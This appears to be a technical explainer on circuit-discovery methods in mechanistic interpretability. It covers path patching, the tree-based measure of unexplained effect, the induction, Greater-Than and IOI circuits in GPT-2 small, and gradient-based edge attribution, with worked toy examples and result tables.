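| Edge $f_1 \to f_2$ | 0 | 9 | 21 | −27 |
| Path $f_0 \to f_1 \to f_2$ | 1 | 9 | 24 | −24 |
| Path $f_0 \to f_1 \to$ output | 9 | 1 | 40 | −8 |

Cutting either edge on the path has a different effect from switching off the path alone. Cutting the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ also blocks the route from $f_0$ through $f_1$ directly to the output, which accounts for the extra 8. Cutting the edge from $f_1$ to $f_2$ also removes from $f_2$'s input what $f_1$ would have computed from $x$ alone, which accounts for the extra 3.

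### A separate input for every path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wanted to test claims about many paths at once, such as "only these fifteen paths matter". They rewrite the network as a tree. Wherever several components read the same value, each gets its own copy of everything that produced it, back to the input. The tree then has one copy of the input for each path. For the three-layer network, it is

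$$G_T(x_0, \dots, x_7) = f_2\big(f_1(f_0(x_7) + x_6) + f_0(x_5) + x_4\big) + f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all eight copies are equal, this gives the original output. Setting only $x_7$ to 0 switches off the path through all three components and gives 24. Setting both $x_7$ and $x_3$ to 0 cuts the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ and gives 16. So every edge or node patch is a patch on some set of paths, but many sets of paths don't correspond to any edge or node.

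A hypothesis names a set $P$ of important paths. To test it, the researcher gives these paths the original input $x_r$ and all the others the counterfactual input $x_c$:

$$G_H(x_r, x_c) = G_T(x_0, x_1, \dots), \qquad x_i = \begin{cases} x_r & \text{if path } i \text{ is in } P \\ x_c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. The average unexplained effect measures how far it moves:

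$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big]$$

where $G$ is the original network and $\delta$ is a measure of difference, such as the KL divergence between two predictions or the absolute difference in loss. Dividing by the average total effect, which is the result of giving every path the counterfactual input, puts this on a common scale:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUE}(H)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\big]}$$

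In the toy network, the hypothesis that every path matters except the one through all three components has an unexplained effect of 24. The total effect is 48, so the hypothesis explains 50%. A hypothesis that includes every path explains 100% by definition. The proportion explained can be negative if keeping some paths does more damage than replacing them all.

Such a tree would be too large to write out for GPT-2 small. In each layer, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and $26^{12}$ paths (about 95 quadrillion), even before splitting heads into queries, keys and values. The calculation remains manageable because all the unimportant paths get the same counterfactual input. Many branches of the tree are then identical, so the program computes each distinct branch only once.

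Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues have other reasons for using a single counterfactual. Suppose three components compute the same thing and a later one averages them. If all three receive the same counterfactual input, the average is a value the network could produce, but if they receive different ones, it is a mixture that may never occur. Or suppose one component erases part of the input by writing its negative. The path through this component and the path around it have effects that cancel out, but the test detects this only if both paths carry the same input. Causal scrubbing, an earlier method from Chan and colleagues, generally draws more than one counterfactual sample and can also test claims about what a component represents.

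A low unexplained effect means that the chosen paths are sufficient, but the list may still be incomplete. For example, in a majority vote among five identical components, any three explain the entire effect.

### Testing the textbook account of induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to check how well the standard account of induction describes a real model, a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. After the text "I missed you so bad I missed you so", the model should predict "bad". According to the account, a first-layer head marks the earlier "bad" as the token after "so", and an induction head in the second layer uses this mark to find and copy "bad".

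They identified head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads from the attention patterns. They then measured the loss on each token in 100,000 pieces of web text that the model hadn't seen in training. When both induction heads received another text chosen at random, the loss changed by an average of 0.702 per token. The percentages below are relative to this baseline.

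| Paths included | Value | Query | Key | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.5% | 28.2% |
| With position-specific paths | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| With longer context | | | | 55.2% |
| With copying that needs no match | | | | 73.5% |

In the standard account, the value reads only the embedding of the token to be copied, the query reads only the embedding of the current token, and the key reads only the output of head 0.0. Each of these claims explains about half to two thirds of the effect when tested alone, but together they explain only 28.2%.

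The first additions concern first-layer heads that attend partly from a token to itself. Such a head writes a transformed copy of that token, which the induction heads can read alongside the embedding. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore let the query and value read the relevant token through all eight first-layer heads. To test the query, they computed it from a mixed input with the true token at the current position and counterfactual tokens everywhere else. For the key, they included all eight heads but let them read only the token just before the one to be copied. The combined score rose to 48.6%.

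The key had barely improved, which suggested that even earlier tokens mattered. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, so the model might match a longer sequence, such as "you so" instead of "so" alone. Including three tokens of context in the query and key, the shortest window that worked well, raised the score to 55.2%.

To find out what was still missing, they replaced the unimportant paths into head 1.5 with values from various other texts and recorded whether the loss on each token rose or fell. It tended to rise on names that had already appeared, such as "Bat" in an article about the musician Jon Batiste. They concluded that head 1.5 also does something simpler than induction, which is to raise the probability of earlier tokens that are likely to be repeated, whatever came before them. A comparison of two sets of tokens supports this. The account with longer context left about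 24% of the head's effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, but about 54% on repeated tokens outside the 200 most common. Letting the key of head 1.5 read the token at its own position, directly or through the first layer, brought the total explained to 73.5%.

Some of this rise is expected, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose each addition after seeing where the previous version failed, and adding enough paths always leads to 100%. But the small gain for the key shows that not every change helped. The standard account seems to describe a real mechanism that explains less than a third of what these two heads do on ordinary text. Even the final version leaves about a quarter of their effect unexplained.

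### Tracing Greater-Than back from the logits

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna and colleagues used path patching to build a whole circuit. They gave GPT-2 small prompts containing the start year of a war or other event, and scored it by the probability of later end years minus the probability of all other end years. The start year in the counterfactual prompt ends in "01", so a patched component should favour almost any end year.

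Working backwards from the logits, they first patched each component's direct connection to the logits at the last token. The MLPs of layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 stood out. They then looked for components that act through these MLPs. For MLP 10, they patched two paths from each candidate to the logits at once, one through MLP 10 alone and one through MLP 10 and then MLP 11. An edge patch into MLP 10 would also have included MLP 10's effect on the attention heads of layer 11, which weren't part of the circuit.

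All the later MLPs depended strongly on the MLPs before them. MLP 9 also relied on head 9.1, and MLP 8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8. These heads attend to the start year and copy it to the last position.

Path patching also separated each MLP's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later MLPs. For MLP 8, switching off the direct connection lowered the score by 14%, and switching off the routes through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. The drops were 28% and 32% for MLP 9, and 56% and 16% for MLP 10. These results are consistent with the MLPs' outputs. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years above the start year, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the first 50 years after it. MLP 8's output shows no such cutoff and mainly affects the logits through later MLPs.

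The same technique works on single neurons. Hanna and colleagues patched the direct contribution of each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons and found that most had almost no effect. No single neuron can make the comparison, because the cutoff has to move with the start year, and each neuron adds a fixed pattern of scores to the years that the input can only scale. Adding up the contributions of the ten most important neurons gives an imperfect version of the comparison.

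To test the circuit, they ran its paths on the original prompt and the rest of the model on the counterfactual prompt. The score was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the full model. They report this as 89.5% recovery, although 72.7 divided by 81.7 gives 89.0%. In the reverse test, which ran the circuit's nodes on the counterfactual prompt and everything else on the original, the score fell to −36.6%.

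They also tried other circuits of similar size in similar places. Those with none of the right heads or none of the right MLPs performed very badly. Once a circuit had at least one intact path from the input through a head and an MLP to the logits, each further component it shared with the original circuit improved its score. The score therefore depended on connected paths, not just on the number of components.

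The circuit also worked on some related prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY stands for two digits, and 88.9% on a similar prompt about prices. On a rising series of years, it recovered only 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% after the researchers added MLP 7 and two more heads. When the prompt gives the year a war ended and the model must predict the year it started, GPT-2 small uses the Greater-Than circuit and wrongly predicts a later year.

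### Searching for paths automatically

Tracing a circuit like this takes many runs and a lot of judgement. The simplest automatic search adds heads in order of their individual effects. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried it on their prompt about an organisation's estimate of a number. Keeping only the paths through two of GPT-2 small's heads recovered 72.8%, and keeping the paths through eight recovered 98.0%. This search identifies which heads are sufficient, but not how they are connected.

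Accelerated Path Patching (APP), by Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), reduces the number of heads before the search starts. They score each head with a pruning method (a technique for shrinking models) that combines the size of the head's weights with its activations. A second version of the score uses the difference between activations on the original and counterfactual prompts, because the first version tends to discard heads that respond only to the task. They keep every head that either version selects and run an automated form of Wang and colleagues' search on those heads. Each head with a large enough effect becomes a receiver, and the search continues with the heads before it.

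On five tasks in four models of up to 7 billion parameters, pruning removed 56% of the heads on average. The combined method needed 2.5 to 15 times fewer arithmetic operations than the full search, but its circuits restored 70.4% of the logit difference on average, compared with 76.0% for the full search. One of the largest losses was on the IOI task in GPT-2 large, where the full search found 193 heads that restored 92.6%, while APP found 92 of the same heads, which restored 68.3%. Pruning had already discarded almost half of the 193, and the later search cannot recover them. The method also leaves out MLPs, so in its present form it could not have found the Greater-Than circuit.

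Brunello and colleagues search for complete paths instead of connections between pairs of heads. They start at the logits and extend each path backwards one component at a time, calculate its effect with the formulas above, and drop it if the effect is below a threshold. This assumes that a longer path never matters more than the part of it already examined, which can be false when effects cancel. If one extension of a path adds 8 to the score and another subtracts 8, the shared part has no effect and the search drops both.

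On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, their search found 97.5% of the nodes in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand, but only 47.6% of its edges. They also entered the method in a public benchmark that measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's, where 0 is the best score.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
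| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gradient-based estimate (best variant) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Complete paths, counterfactual values | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Complete paths, removed outright | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The path search does as well as edge patching in GPT-2 small but much worse than the gradient methods in Qwen-2.5. Brunello and colleagues suspect that it found too few edges in Qwen-2.5, because a deeper model has many more paths and the search keeps testing the same edges in new combinations. The benchmark also accepts only scores for edges, so they had to score each edge by adding up the scores of the paths that contain it. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether knowing the paths is an advantage.

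### Do single edges miss the chain?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, argue that testing edges one at a time misses causal relationships that involve several edges, such as a chain $A \to B \to C$ or two causes of the same effect. They draw on earlier work by Mueller for two problems, preemption and non-transitivity. In preemption, cutting a connection has no effect because another cause then produces the same result, as happens with the backup heads. In non-transitivity, $A$ affects $B$ and $B$ affects $C$, but $A$ doesn't affect $C$.

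Importance can easily fail to be transitive in a graph of important edges. Suppose head $B$ passes a name from $A$ to $D$ and a position from $E$ to $C$. All four edges matter, so the graph contains the path $A \to B \to C$, but no information travels along it. Patching the path would reveal this, but an edge-by-edge search can't.

In *Skill Path*, a later version of the work, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to path patching and the tree construction, arguing that these also replace the activation of only one node or edge. This is fair for the four-pass procedure, which lets the receiver's change spread along every onward route. It is less convincing for the tree, which gives each path its own input and separated the two routes out of $f_1$ in the toy network.

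Their own solution is to split each MLP's output by its inputs. If $a$ is the output of the attention heads and $x$ the rest of the stream, they write

$$\mathrm{mlp}(a + x) = \mathrm{mlp}(a) + \mathrm{mlp}(x) + c(a, x)$$

where the compensation term $c$ is whatever remains. In the toy network, $f_1$ computes $(2+1)^2 = 9$, which splits into 4 from $f_0$, 1 from $x$ and a compensation term of 4 that needs both. The tree counts the compensation term as part of the effect of cutting the route from $f_0$, so $f_1$ falls by 8. With Chen and colleagues' split, removing that route's own term lowers $f_1$ by only 4. Their version makes the paths independent of each other, but the paths they extract leave out the compensation terms, and with them everything an MLP computes by combining its inputs.

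They applied this to GPT-2 small to find paths for general skills such as induction. For each sample, they extracted one graph from the original text and one from each of two altered texts that lack the skill. They kept the paths that occurred often in the original texts' graphs but not in the others. The 2026 version extracts these graphs with ACDC by default, so it still tests edges one at a time. The method also selects paths by how often they appear, without measuring each path's own effect.

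In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues removed the selected paths from the extracted graphs. On induction samples, removing the 466 induction paths lowered agreement with the original output from 100% to 0%, while removing 500 random paths lowered it to 29%. The paths are clearly important, but the test barely distinguishes between skills, because removing the paths for any one skill left at most 8% agreement on the samples for every other skill. Chen and colleagues argue that complex skills contain the paths of simpler ones, which would explain this overlap. A fragile graph would also explain it, and removing just 50 random paths changed 38% to 54% of the outputs.

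## A worked map: how GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues used path patching to map how GPT-2 small solves the IOI task. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the names in the prompt. The table gives the result for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", starting from the output.

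| Heads | Position where they are on | Where they attend | What they act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (Name Movers) | "to" | "Mary" | Logits, in favour of "Mary" |
| 10.7, 11.10 (Negative Name Movers) | "to" | "Mary" | Logits, against "Mary" |
| 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 (Backup Name Movers) | "to" | Varies | Logits, mainly once the Name Movers are off |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 (S-Inhibition) | "to" | Second "John" | Queries of the Name Movers |
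| 0.1, 3.0 (Duplicate Token) | Second "John" | First "John" | Values of the S-Inhibition heads |
| 5.5, 6.9 (Induction) | Second "John" | "went" | Values of the S-Inhibition heads |
| 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 (weaker versions of the previous two groups) | Second "John" | Diffuse | Keys of the S-Inhibition heads |
| 2.2, 4.11 (Previous Token) | "went" | First "John" | Keys of the induction heads |

### From the logits back to the names

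Patching each head's path to the logits at the last token picked out five heads. Three of them, the Name Movers, raise the logit difference. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated each one's output if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the head's top five tokens in over 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The Name Movers copy whichever name they attend to, so they have to attend to the right one. To find what directs their attention, Wang and colleagues studied their queries at "to". They set aside the values, which the heads copy, and the keys, because "Mary" comes so early that the residual stream there probably contains little about the task. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called the S-Inhibition heads, had a strong effect through the queries. Patching all four paths at once made the Name Movers attend less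 to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

These heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John", but they reduce attention to the first. Some earlier head must therefore have brought information about the first "John" to the second. Wang and colleagues found four heads that act on the S-Inhibition heads' values at that position. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend directly to the first "John", and heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token after it. *Talking Heads* (2024) uses one of these connections, from 3.0 into the values of 7.9, as its example of value composition, in which one head writes information that a later head moves elsewhere.

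Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, but in the IOI circuit the S-Inhibition heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues didn't investigate how this works. Path patching into the induction heads' keys identified 2.2 and 4.11 as the previous-token heads these induction heads rely on.

Most of these heads behave the same way outside the task. On a sequence of 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the same token.

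### The heads that work against the right answer

Wang and colleagues guessed that the Negative Name Movers, 10.7 and 11.10, limit the loss when the model is wrong by hedging its prediction. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more specific function. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its probability. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

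The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

In IOI the right answer happens to be a copied name, so a mechanism that improves predictions on ordinary text works against it.

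### Why the position is part of the claim

Head 3.0 runs at every token, but the circuit includes it only at the second "John". The circuit therefore contains 18% of the model's heads but only 1.1% of its head-position pairs. The 1.1% figure assumes a prompt of about 16 tokens, which is consistent with the published templates. They range from 14 to 20 tokens, with a mean of 16.1, if each word and punctuation mark counts as one token.

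Wang and colleagues expected GPT-2 small to make more mistakes on prompts that repeat both names, since it relies on finding which name is repeated. After they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) then ran the circuit itself on similar prompts made from their own templates.

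| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The numbers are logit differences. The circuit does better than the model on prompts where both names repeat, although the algorithm it supposedly carries out, discarding the repeated name, cannot choose between them. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the positions where the circuit's heads are switched off. In the full model, the duplicate-token heads also mark the second "Mary" as a repeat, but the circuit switches them off there, so only "John" is marked. Head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two names in the full model, but in the circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary".

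Nainani and colleagues restored the paths from the second "Mary" through the same duplicate-token and previous-token heads. This added 10 edges to the 110 in their version of the circuit, but no new heads. These edges bring the circuit's score only slightly closer to the model's when "Mary" appears twice, but when it appears three times, 20 added edges close most of the gap. A list of heads without positions could not distinguish these circuits.

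### Two signals on the same connections

The S-Inhibition heads could steer the Name Movers away from "John" by passing on the name or by passing on its location. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by patching in the four heads' outputs from other prompts, while the rest of the model ran on the original. They built the prompts from three changes, which they also combined:

- Replacing both names with random ones, which keeps the position of the repeated name but makes its identity irrelevant.
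- Swapping the two names in the first clause, which keeps "John" as the repeated name but moves its first mention to where "Mary" was.
- Replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which reverses both signals.

In the table, the position signal $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the repeated name first appears where it does in the original prompt, and −1 if it first appears where the other name was. The token signal $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original repeated name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name.

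| Names in the prompt that supplies the outputs | $S_{\text{pos}}$ | $S_{\text{tok}}$ | Logit difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … John | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna, Paul … Paul | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John, Mary … Mary | 1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John, Mary … John | −1 | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Paul, Anna … Paul | −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary, John … Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 |

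The last column comes from the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to these results:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the token signal. Reversing the position signal alone makes the model score "John" above "Mary". Reversing both signals makes that gap almost as large as the normal gap in favor of "Mary".

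Wang and colleagues report that the formula has a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference. All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, which suggests that it is missing a constant. Adding 0.28 reduces the mean error to about 3%. The model seems to have a small preference for "Mary" that doesn't depend on either signal.

The six prompts can't show whether the position signal encodes the order of the names or the distance between the two mentions of "John", because swapping the names changes both. When Wang and colleagues took the four heads' outputs from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the mentions, the logit difference was almost the same (3.57, compared with 3.56). This rules out absolute position, and they expected the signal to encode the distance. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*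 (2025) instead describes it as whether "John" first appears before or after "Mary", or equivalently whether the token after that first "John" is "and" or "went".

The source of the position signal is clearer. When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs that carried altered position signals, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads. Changing only the repeated name had less than 8% of that effect, which suggests that the model makes little use of the name from these heads. The S-Inhibition heads may get it directly from the second "John", whose embedding contains it. Some later summaries, including *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), nonetheless credit the duplicate-token heads with passing on both the name and its position.

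### What the map leaves out

The map contains only attention heads, but the model also needs its MLPs for the task. When Wang and colleagues switched off the first MLP, the logit difference changed sign. Switching off any one of the other 11 had little effect, but switching off all 11 together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

The map also doesn't explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Wang and colleagues used path patching into these heads' queries and found no head with a significant effect. They didn't check whether the duplicate-token heads' weights compare tokens and copy positions, as the proposed function requires. The number of backup heads is partly arbitrary, since they kept only heads that had an effect above 2% and weren't already in another group.

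### The same heads in another task

A circuit for one kind of sentence would be more useful if the model used the same parts for other tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the same types of heads for IOI in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model. They then compared that circuit with the one for a different task, in which the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one.

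Path patching, keeping the top 2% of heads at each stage, found 32 heads across the two circuits, and 25 of them (78%) belonged to both. The tasks shared the heads that detect repetition and those that copy the answer. The IOI circuit also had three inhibition heads and one negative head, while the colour circuit had three heads that collect information about the question. The shared heads therefore make up 25 of the 29 heads in the IOI circuit and 25 of the 28 in the colour circuit.

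GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but attended to all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues tested whether these heads could still direct the copying heads as they do in IOI. At the last token, they forced the three inhibition heads and the negative head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

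| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The higher accuracy was to be expected, because the researchers gave the model the answer by choosing which colours to attend to. The negative head directly lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was bound to help. After the intervention on the inhibition heads, the copying heads also attended less to the wrong colours, and their contributions to the logits roughly tripled on average. This is stronger evidence, and it shows that the connection from inhibition heads to copying heads works in a task where the model doesn't normally use it to good effect.

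The circuits for other tasks overlap much less with the IOI circuit. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. Of the five heads it lists as most important, only head 0.1 is also in the IOI circuit. Removing that head lowered performance by 44% to 79%, depending on the type of sequence.

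A head used in both tasks may also do different things in each. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined the features that all 144 heads in GPT-2 small write and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated functions. Merullo and colleagues' experiment is more informative than a count of shared heads because it tests how the heads interact.

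### Why the circuit misses the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name in slightly under 1% of IOI prompts. A rule that always gave the right answer would therefore agree with the model on over 99% of prompts while explaining none of its mistakes. For this reason, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of prompt separately in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. When they replaced the outputs of the switched-off heads with averages, the IOI circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong.

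They then searched 3,574 candidate heads and positions for ones to add. The final version has 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, it reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit. Agreement on the other prompts fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Similar sets of random additions reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors, so having more heads on explains only part of the improvement.

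With the added heads, the circuit reproduced 137 of the full model's errors that the original circuit did not make. Zhang and colleagues traced these errors to two causes, one of which is the object in the sentence. For "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the original circuit correctly gives "Sara", while the full model and the extended circuit give "Courtney". The added heads pass on information about "bone", which changes what the S-Inhibition heads write. Transferring this change to the Name Movers' queries in the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. Replacing the information from the object position with what it would be for "snack" restored the right answer in 107 cases, but 68 of those corrections disappeared when the researchers held the S-Inhibition heads' outputs fixed.

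The other cause is the Name Movers' keys at the right name, which Wang and colleagues had set aside. Five heads in the first layer, including 0.1 and 0.10, write to that position, and later MLPs transform the result. Replacing the original circuit's keys there with the extended circuit's reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while changing the keys at any other position reproduced none. The original circuit already included heads 0.1 and 0.10, but only at the second mention of the subject.

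These omissions matter because researchers use the circuit to judge whether automatic methods find the right components. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls IOI the most-replicated task in the field and compares the heads found by six algorithms with the published list. An algorithm can score lower for finding one of the missing parts.

Another problem is that the circuit is well known, so an AI agent that searches for it and returns the right heads may be remembering them from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and names several of its heads, including 10.10 as a backup and 6.9 as an induction head, but wrongly attributes the study to Anthropic.

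## Estimating the effect of every edge with gradients

Measuring the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on 100 pairs of prompts takes more than three million forward passes, and measuring smaller parts, such as neurons, takes far more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single 1,024-token prompt.

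Attribution patching replaces these runs with a calculation from gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes as each number in a vector changes, and a single backward pass can compute the gradients at all of a model's internal values. Nanda proposed the technique, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied it to every edge of a model in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Their version, edge attribution patching (EAP), needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges the model has. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so in GPT-2 small EAP takes about as much computation as patching four edges.

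### From a patch to a gradient

Treat the metric $M$, such as the logit difference, as a function of the input to one receiver $r$, with everything after $r$ recomputing as usual. Patching the edge from a sender $s$ adds $\Delta_s = o'_s - o_s$ to that input. A Taylor expansion gives the resulting change in the metric:

$$M\big(x^{(r)} + \Delta_s\big) - M\big(x^{(r)}\big) = \Delta_s \cdot \nabla_r M + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta_s H_r \Delta_s^\top + \dots$$

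Here $\nabla_r M$ is the gradient of the metric at the receiver's input on the original prompt, and $H_r$ is the matrix of second derivatives. EAP keeps only the first term, so the attribution score of the edge is

$$\text{score}(s \to r) = (o'_s - o_s) \cdot \nabla_r M$$

The run on the counterfactual input gives $o'_s$, the run on the original input gives $o_s$, and the backward pass gives the gradients. All senders into a receiver share one gradient, because the receiver's input is the sum of their outputs and a small change to that sum has the same effect whichever sender it comes from. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receiving inputs, counting each head's query, key and value separately. One vector for each sender and each receiving input is enough to calculate all 32,491 edge scores as dot products. The basic method then sums each edge's scores over token positions and averages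 them over prompts.

### The toy network again

In the two-component network, where $f_1(a) = a^2$, cutting the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ lowers the input of $f_1$ from 3 to 1 and has an exact effect of −8.

EAP gives −12. The sender's output changes by −2, the slope of $a^2$ at $a = 3$ is 6, and $-2 \times 6 = -12$. This assumes that the slope stays at 6, but it falls to 2 as $a$ drops from 3 to 1. The second-order term that EAP leaves out is $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2 \cdot (-2)^2 = 4$, which accounts for the whole error.

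In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov reduce such errors by averaging the gradient over several inputs. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows from integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input a prediction depends on. It blends the token embeddings $z$ of the original prompt with the embeddings $z'$ of the counterfactual and runs the model on $m$ of these blends:

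$$\text{score}(s \to r) = (o'_s - o_s) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_r M\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

In the toy network, the input of $f_1$ rises steadily from 0 to 3 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and the slope rises from 0 to 6. With many steps the average slope is 3, so the score is $-2 \times 3 = -6$. This is too small in magnitude because blending the inputs changes both of the terms that $f_1$ reads, while the edge patch changes only one. The patch moves the input of $f_1$ from 3 to 1, where the average slope is 4, so its actual effect is $-2 \times 4 = -8$.

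| Method | Edge $f_0 \to f_1$ | Edge $x \to f_1$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, one edge at a time | −8 | −5 | −13 |
| EAP | −12 | −6 | −18 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | −7.2 | −3.6 | −10.8 |
| EAP-IG, many steps | −6 | −3 | −9 |

Cutting both edges together changes the output by exactly −9, which is also the sum of the two EAP-IG scores in the limit. Exact patching double-counts the part of the square that depends on both inputs, while EAP-IG divides it between the two edges. EAP-IG's scores can therefore be worse estimates of single patches but better estimates of the effect of switching off many edges at once.

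Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov use five steps. Using five steps brings the toy estimate closer to −8, but only because their sum includes the original input, where the slope is steepest, and omits the counterfactual input.

Another version, EAP-IG-activations, blends the sender's output instead of the prompt's embeddings. It gives exactly −8 here because the other input to $f_1$ keeps its original value. In a deep model it is still an approximation, because changing a sender's whole output also changes other components that affect the gradient. It also takes longer, since the number of passes grows with the number of layers.

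Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out another inaccuracy in EAP-IG, which averages the gradients and then multiplies by the sender's total change. A related method, conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step of the path by the change in the sender's output over that step. The two methods agree if the sender's output changes at a constant rate, as it does for $f_0$, but the output of a component with a sharp threshold may change only over a small part of the path.

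### Flat regions and cancelling effects

Overestimating an edge's effect is less harmful than missing the edge, because the researcher can check the estimate by patching. If the toy network's original input were 0 and its counterfactual 1, the slope of $a^2$ at the starting point would be zero, so EAP would give the edge from $f_0$ a score of 0, although patching it would raise the output by 4. EAP-IG with many steps would give 6, which is too large but doesn't miss the edge.

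The same thing happens to every edge if the metric is the KL divergence from the model's normal output. With nothing patched, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so all its gradients are zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used other metrics, such as the logit difference. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because the model's output on a blended input differs from its normal output. KL divergence is useful for tasks that don't have one right and one wrong answer to compare.

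In attention heads, the flat regions come from the softmax. Suppose a head splits its attention between "Mary" and "John", and the score of "Mary" is higher by 8. The softmax gives "Mary" a weight of 0.9997. A patch to the query that makes the two scores equal would lower this weight to 0.5, but the slope at the starting point is so small that a linear estimate predicts a drop of only 0.0027.

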